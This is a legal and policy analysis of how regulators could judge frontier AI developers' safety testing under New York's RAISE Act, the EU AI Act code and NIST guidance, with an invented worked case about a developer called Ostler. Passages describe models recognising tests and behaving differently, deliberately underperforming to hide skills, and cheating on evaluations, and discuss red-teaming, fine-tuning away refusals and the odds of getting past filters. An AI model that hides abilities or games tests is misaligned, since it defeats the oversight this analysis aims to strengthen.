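The network leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These are the tests most relevant to the catastrophes in the RAISE Act. NIST has begun to fill one of the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, with comments open until 22 February. (SI is short for "Super Intelligence", meaning AI.)

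NIST's other testing documents would be less useful to an enforcer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a NIST report, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The method is meant to be customisable, so it has the familiar drawback of letting the company choose its own target. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST also warns in the draft that tuning a system to do well on a benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance.

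A government testing standard is also unusable for enforcement if developers can't read it, because they haven't had fair notice of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the administration has declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An enforcer could consider that companies in the programme may know what federal testers expect, but couldn't assume the same of anybody else.

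### What signing the EU code does

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes close to imposing a duty to test well. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice explains how developers can meet these requirements.

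The chapter's Appendix 3 comes closer than any other official document to defining adequate testing. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). Under the appendix, developers should also elicit at least as much from a model as realistic misusers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

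The code goes further than American practice in requiring independent evaluation. CSIS notes that the AI Act itself doesn't mandate outside evaluations, and that American states disagree about them. Under the code, a developer must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty. An investigator would want to see evidence of the search, because one that began a week before the release would be hard to defend as a proper search.

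Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can consider their commitments when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply, and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

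Adhering to the code gives a developer weaker protection than following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, as far as the standard covers its duties. Signatories of the code get no such presumption, and under the code's own terms adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. If the evidence about a developer's testing were evenly balanced, the presumption would favour a developer that had followed a harmonised standard, while a signatory would still have to persuade the Commission. The standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so developers of frontier models will probably rely on the code for some time.

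Developers of new models have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Four months is too short for much guidance to have emerged on what "state of the art" means in a contested case, and a court ruling on it is probably years away.

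A New York enforcer can't charge anyone with breaking the European code, but the code could still be good evidence of what is feasible. A developer that gave outside evaluators access to a model to comply with the code would struggle to argue in New York that doing so was impractical, particularly if it was the same model. The developer would answer that it was obeying a European law, which doesn't show what care American law requires. *Trimarco v. Klein* gives that answer some support, because the landlord there won a new trial after the jury heard about a safety-glass statute that didn't cover his building. It would be safer for the enforcer to offer the developer's actual European testing as evidence of practice and leave out the European legal duty. However, if the developer's published framework commits it to following the code, breaking that commitment could violate the RAISE Act directly.

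### Certificates and auditors

A developer accused of careless testing may present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in response. The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and keep improving. One control calls for the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and the criteria it will use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

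The certificate therefore shows that an independent auditor checked whether the developer had a working system for managing AI, but not whether the testers tried hard enough to make a model misbehave. A developer with excellent approval procedures could still approve a weak test. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products, so an investigator should ask for its stated scope, the list of excluded controls and the auditor's report. If the company lacks a record that its own certified procedures required, that gap would be more useful in a case than the certificate.

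STREAM has the opposite strengths. It lists what a developer should disclose about a particular test, including how the test relates to a real threat, which version of the model was tested and how humans performed on the same task. An outside expert could use those details to judge whether the test was rigorous. But a developer could run a poor test and still report it fully, and STREAM covers only chemical and biological risks so far. NIST outlined a broader testing standard in 2025 and plans to pass a draft to a private-sector committee, which may eventually produce a standard that auditors could apply.

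Auditors will soon need standards for judging AI testing. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls were working, and a board committee to review the results. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

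The companies have since agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

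The January deadline is for what the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post. That wording suggests that each company will write its own standards rather than meet a shared minimum for AI safety. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before those standards have to exist, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

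An audit compares something with a criterion. A financial auditor, for example, checks a company's accounts against accounting rules the company didn't write. If an AI developer's minimum standard is only that it "reviews" agents' access to outside systems, an auditor who finds one review a year can report that the control is working.

Developers and auditors could avoid this without waiting for a new law. Their contract could require the auditor to check red-teaming against AI 800-1 and to check benchmark testing against the international network's guidance. It could also require the auditor to identify the evidence behind each conclusion, as the FTC's order requires of GoDaddy's assessor. An investigator should ask for the contract before reading the audit report, because the contract shows what the auditor was hired to look at.

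The accord may matter more as evidence of industry custom than as a promise. If all six companies hire outside auditors, a large developer without one will differ from most of its closest competitors and will struggle to argue that auditing is impractical. A signatory that announced an audit and never commissioned one could also face a charge of deception under state law, regardless of how the White House responded.

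### Good testing and safe models

Suppose a developer follows every recommendation in AI 800-1, finds nothing alarming and releases a model that a criminal then uses to cause a disaster. Another developer asks its model fifty easy questions and releases it, and nothing bad happens. An enforcer who judges testing by what happened afterwards will go after the first developer, which tested carefully but reached the wrong answer, instead of the second, which was careless and lucky. Whether a developer tested properly is a question about its conduct, and records can mostly settle it even though current test results almost never prove scientifically that a model is safe.

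One problem is that models sometimes infer that they may be under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's behaviour may shift when its instructions contain a hint of testing that is unlikely to appear in real use. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

An enforcer can still judge the developer's conduct. The network advises evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness of being tested and to discuss how that might affect the results. It adds that a model may be aware of a test without expressing it. A developer that searched its transcripts for signs of awareness and published what it found has followed the best advice available, although its results remain uncertain. A developer that found such signs and then announced that testing showed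 its model was trustworthy may have made a misleading statement.

A test that reveals a dangerous ability is usually stronger evidence than a test that fails to find one, because a model might hide a skill by failing on purpose, but it can't break into a network without the skill to do so. The main exception is cheating. A model may find the answers online or exploit a mistake in the test, though an evaluator who reads the transcripts can often catch this.

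The details of a test affect how much its result proves. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into a simulated company network on every run. The evaluator had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model more starting access than intended. An opponent could fairly say the result overstates what the model would achieve against a real company. But if the transcripts show that the model also found and used weaknesses the extra access didn't reveal, the error reduces the weight of the result without making it worthless.

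If the evaluator discloses the mistake, readers can make that adjustment. A mistake in the other direction would be more dangerous and harder to notice. If a broken tool had stopped the model from connecting to the network, the model would have scored zero, and a developer eager to release it might not have asked why. Before accepting a surprisingly reassuring result, an investigator should check whether anybody looked for a fault.

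Scores from a single attempt can also mislead. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which each agent attempted the same task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Two agents with the same average score can therefore need very different safeguards, because one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. The researchers urge NIST to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof that a system is reliable.

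An enforcer should look at a model's best or worst performance depending on what the developer claimed. For a dangerous ability, the best performance matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a model completes a step in an attack on 20% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a developer that reported "20%" as reassurance would have understated the risk.

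A safeguard's worst performance matters. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous request past a filter that stops 97% of them. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a filter that catches a trick once will often catch it again, and a developer may ban the user long before the hundredth try. Both points are reasonable defences, but the developer should have gathered evidence for them before the release.

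If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by criminals would produce around 100 successes. This estimate assumes that the red team's attempts resemble the criminals', which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

An enforcer has a much better case when the charge concerns the developer's testing. It can use records to show that the developer tested an earlier version, tuned its safeguards on the same questions it used for its reported results, gave the red team only an afternoon or ignored an obvious fault. To prove that a model was unsafe to release, the enforcer would also have to win the scientific argument about the model's safety. In the developer's defence, a good result from a proper test shows that it had grounds for its decision, which is all that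 negligence law requires, but the result doesn't entitle it to tell the public that the model is safe.

Unlike most evidence of carelessness, evaluations can be repeated. If a developer has kept the released model and enough detail to reproduce its tests, an independent expert can run them again with proper elicitation and see whether they would have revealed the danger. If so, the result could be strong evidence in a negligence suit that the poor testing caused the harm. The expert would have to use only the methods available at the time of the release, since testers keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do. An enforcer who opens an investigation should ask the developer on the first day to preserve the exact model version, its safeguards and the test materials.

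## A worked example with one developer and three benchmarks

The company Ostler and its model, records and costs are invented, but the laws and outside benchmarks are real. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any account of how a case under it would go is a prediction.

In March 2027 Ostler releases a model after two weeks of testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In its published framework, Ostler promises to test "with our best elicitation methods" and to obtain outside review "where appropriate". Its testers used only the ordinary model and skipped fine-tuned testing, in which testers train a copy of the model further so that it stops refusing and gets better at the dangerous task. No outsider reviewed their work. On release day Ostler tells the public that the model's safeguards are "robust". The model has harmed nobody so far.

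### Before choosing a benchmark

An investigator first checks whether the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies. Ostler trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and its group earned $900 million in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer. The Act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", which should include a chatbot open to New Yorkers.

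Ostler's test records may not last. The 2025 text would have made developers keep detailed test records, but the amended text that the New York State Senate publishes only requires them to keep, for five years, the passages they redacted from their public documents. A letter asking Ostler to preserve its test logs should therefore go out on the first day. The attorney general can also subpoena the logs before she sues, if she is considering a case under section 349, the state's general consumer-protection law.

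The investigator then collects each benchmark as it stood in March 2027. NIST may have replaced version 1.0 of its AI framework by then.

### Ostler against NIST's framework

If version 1.0 and its 2024 Generative AI Profile still apply, Ostler could dismiss many of the profile's suggestions as irrelevant to it. But it could hardly dismiss those on testing, because NIST limited the public working group that informed the profile to four subjects, including pre-deployment testing.

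Even so, the finding against Ostler is weak. NIST doesn't set a minimum length for testing. It suggests that developers check whether fine-tuning has weakened their safeguards, but Ostler skipped a different test. The missing review is closer to a departure from NIST's guidance, which suggests policies for both internal and external evaluation, and testers who did not help develop the model. The investigator would need Ostler's testing policy, the minutes of the release decision, and a list of the testers showing who had worked on the model.

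Ostler's best defence is that the framework is voluntary and lets each organisation choose its actions. If Ostler's testers came from a separate safety team and its policy allowed for outsiders, it could claim to have followed the suggestions.

No New York provision makes this departure from NIST's framework unlawful, unless Ostler had committed itself to the practice it skipped.

### Ostler against its own promises and its peers

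The word "our" makes the promise about elicitation more useful to an enforcer, who only has to prove that Ostler had a better method than the one it used, not which method is the best in the world. Suppose Ostler's records show that in 2026 it fine-tuned its previous model for the same biology test, and the score rose from 31% to 52%. Ostler then knew that testing the ordinary model understated the danger, and the attorney general could charge it with failing to comply with its own framework. If Ostler had never tried fine-tuned testing, the charge would be much weaker, even though the company would have been no more careful.

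Ostler would answer that a fine-tuned copy is not the model it released. That is a decent defence if customers can't fine-tune the model and its weights are well protected. It fails if Ostler sells fine-tuning as a service, since a customer could then do the fine-tuning that the testers didn't try.

The promise of outside review is much harder to enforce. If a dated memo gives a sensible reason why review was not appropriate for this model, the charge probably fails. If nobody at Ostler ever considered the question, the attorney general could argue that the company didn't apply its own condition. Ostler would reply that it promised to obtain reviews in some cases and never promised to write memos about the others.

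A simpler charge might depend on a single page of Ostler's release report, which had to cover the role of outside evaluators. Ostler complied if it truthfully wrote "none", but if it left the subject out, it failed to publish a compliant document, and the attorney general could prove that from Ostler's website.

The word "robust" is a separate problem. Ostler spent its two weeks testing what the model can do, which doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop anyone from using those capabilities. Unless Ostler also attacked the safeguards, it had almost no basis for calling them robust, however good its biology tests were. If Ostler were accused of making a misleading statement, its lawyers would call "robust" a vague boast that nobody could prove false, and add that its managers believed it. Under the RAISE Act their belief must also have been reasonable, so the investigator should ask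 for every safeguard test Ostler had on release day.

The missing review looks worse when compared with the practice of Ostler's peers than with Ostler's own framework. By late 2026, five leading developers had agreements for a federal centre to test their models before release. From January 2027, large developers' reports in New York should also show which of them used outside evaluators and to what extent. If eight of the last ten comparable releases had outside review, Ostler would have trouble calling such review impractical.

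The White House accord is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its six signatories agreed to plan controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House wording reported by The Jerusalem Post. The companies' external auditors could check those controls without looking at a biology test. The enforcer would also need to find out which companies had kept their pledges.

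Ostler could respond that its rivals are far richer and that some of them invited outsiders in for publicity. New York law doesn't prohibit a developer from falling behind its peers, so this evidence can only support a charge under another law.

### Ostler against an evaluation standard

For the third judgement, the enforcer uses AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse, which leads to the firmest finding on the quality of the tests. Ostler skipped a method that a thief with the model's weights would probably use, so it fell short of the institute's advice on elicitation unless it had documented an alternative that worked as well.

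The investigator can conclude little from the two weeks without knowing how many people were testing. Two full-time testers would put in 160 hours and twenty would put in 1,600. The investigator also needs evidence of the testers' expertise and access to the model, and Ostler's description of the attackers it had in mind. The finding on outside review is milder because the institute treats independence as one consideration in choosing a red team, so a well-separated internal team might be acceptable.

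Ostler's best defence is that AI 800-1 is only a draft. It could not easily claim that the practices were obscure, though. NIST reported that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had sent comments on the first draft, and that the second added an appendix on evaluating models. (Commenting on a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it, so this shows that people knew of the practices, not that they had accepted them.)

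New York law does not require a developer to follow AI 800-1, but it is useful as evidence for the two charges based on Ostler's own words. An expert could use it to explain why fine-tuning counts as an elicitation method and why a company that hadn't seriously attacked its safeguards could not reasonably call them robust.

| | NIST's AI framework | Ostler's framework | Peers' practice | AI 800-1 | New York provision |
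|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of testing | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on rivals' records | Depends on hours and likely attackers | None |
| No fine-tuned test | No clear shortfall | Breach, if Ostler had the method | Depends on rivals' records | Shortfall | RAISE Act: broken framework |
| No outside review | Weak shortfall | Probably no breach | Shortfall, if most rivals use it | Shortfall only if the testers lacked independence | None in the RAISE Act; perhaps unfairness under section 349 |
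| "Robust" safeguards | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Claim unsupported without serious attacks on the safeguards | RAISE Act: misleading statement; section 349: deception |

The attorney general's strongest case against Ostler would therefore be about the fine-tuned test and the word "robust". A safety researcher might worry more about the missing review, but Ostler promised so little about it that the attorney general would have to show that skipping it was unreasonable.

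### Whether the review was worth its cost

To show that, she could use the Sedona Conference's test, which compares the added cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose an outside review costs $2 million and the disaster would do $1 billion of damage. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster, over the model's time on the market, by more than

$2 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.2 percentage points

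Two experts agree that a review would remove nine-tenths of the risk, but they disagree about how large the risk was:

| Expert | Chance without review | Chance with review | Expected harm avoided | Verdict on a $2 million review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's | 1% | 0.1% | $9 million | Unreasonable to skip |
| Ostler's | 0.01% | 0.001% | $90,000 | Reasonable to skip |

The verdict changes at a starting risk of about 0.22%, or one in 450. Nobody can yet measure whether a model is above or below that level. A clean record doesn't help much, because it would take about 1,500 comparable releases without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per release is below 0.2%. Developers have released far fewer comparable models than that, and each new one can do more than those before it.

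The other numbers are uncertain too. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the review saves $9 million even on Ostler's estimate of the risk. If waiting for the review would cost Ostler $10 million in lost profit, the total burden is $12 million, and the review costs more than it saves even on the attorney general's estimate. Ostler could avoid much of that delay, though, by running the review alongside its own tests. Both experts also assume that Ostler would act on the reviewers' findings, since the review wouldn't reduce the risk if management ignored them.

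The same uncertainty affects the legal claim. A practice is unfair under section 349 only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and a judge would hesitate to call an injury "likely" at a 1% chance, let alone at 0.01%. However, the section's current text, in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), counts injuries to people who aren't consumers, which matters because the victims of a biological attack may never have used Ostler's model.

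Section 349 also gives a company a complete defence if its conduct is subject to federal rules or statutes and complies with them. Following NIST's framework shouldn't qualify, because the framework is voluntary.

An enforcer's case is stronger if it rests on precautions so cheap that they are justified on almost any estimate of the risk, rather than on a contested probability. Suppose the fine-tuned test would have cost $50,000. On the attorney general's estimate, it would pay for itself by removing 0.5% of the risk. On Ostler's estimate, it would have to remove half, which is a lot for one test, but the case would no longer depend on choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

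Ostler's own documents may be even better evidence. If its staff had written before the release that the chance of serious misuse was around 1%, the company could hardly rely on 0.01% afterwards. An ignored warning would also help, as would a competitor's invoice for the same kind of review. The charges over broken promises and misleading statements don't depend on the probability of disaster, though the severity of a violation affects the RAISE Act penalty.

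### A model order

An order against Ostler has to be precise enough for a court to punish a breach. These five terms would cover the failures in the case:

1. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, Ostler will fine-tune a copy of the final version to perform each task in Schedule A without refusing, and will test that copy.
2. At least 30 days before the release, Ostler will give an outside evaluator 15 working days of access to the final version, with its safeguards on and off. The evaluator must own no stake in Ostler and must have earned less than 10% of its previous year's revenue from it.
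3. Ostler will not release the model until its chief executive has signed a dated record of the test results, the evaluator's objections and the reasons for going ahead.
4. Ostler will not describe its safeguards as robust, strong or effective against catastrophic misuse unless it publishes, beside the claim, how many attempts testers made to defeat them, how many succeeded and who the testers were.
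5. Ostler will keep every released model, its safeguards and the full test logs for five years, and will produce them within ten business days of a request from the attorney general.

An inspector could check these terms using contracts, logs and dates. Schedule A, which is attached to the order, lists dangerous tasks. The order doesn't refer to the list in Ostler's framework because Ostler could shorten that list at any time.

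The first term still has a gap, since Ostler could fine-tune the copy badly and pass. An outside evaluator should notice if it is competent and independent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), published under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?", takes up that problem in the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. The 10% limit in the second term reduces an evaluator's financial reason to please Ostler but does not ensure competence.

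The RAISE Act alone probably wouldn't let the attorney general obtain any of these terms. Section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), provides only for civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation. That is half of what Ostler saved by skipping the review. California's attorney general could seek up to another $1 million per violation on the same four grounds, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) still shows New York's repealed penalty section as section 1422, so a lawyer drafting the complaint should check the number.

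New York's attorney general would have to use other laws to get an order. Section 349 allows an injunction against deceptive acts, normally after she has given the company five business days to explain itself in writing. It best supports the fourth term, which directly addresses the claim about robust safeguards. She could also argue that Ostler deceived the public by promising its best elicitation methods but using weaker ones, which would support the first and fifth terms.

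Her other route is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" (quoted in a court decision on Leagle). Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, note that the attorney general has recently used this 1956 law even against businesses with little or no consumer contact, so selling mainly to other companies would not by itself protect Ostler.

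Ostler could fairly point to another article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, that expressly lets the attorney general seek injunctions and treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12). The legislature put no such clause in the amended RAISE Act, and it removed the power to seek injunctions that was in the 2025 text. The attorney general would answer that the Act preserves remedies under existing law. She would still have to persuade a judge that one release involved repeated illegality, which would be easier if Ostler had broken the same promise with an earlier model.

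The second and third terms, on outside review and the signed decision, would be the hardest to win in court. Ostler never firmly promised either, so a judge would probably require proof of unfairness, and the parties would again argue over 1% and 0.01%. The attorney general would do better to seek these two terms in a settlement.

Ostler might have reason to agree. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that in March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under New Mexico's consumer-protection laws, for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Ostler's case involves no injured children and a different state's penalties, so that figure doesn't indicate much about what Ostler would pay. But its lawyers would know that a general consumer-protection law can cost a company far more than the RAISE Act's $1 million, and Ostler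 might prefer to pay $2 million for a review of each new model than face a trial about what its testers skipped.
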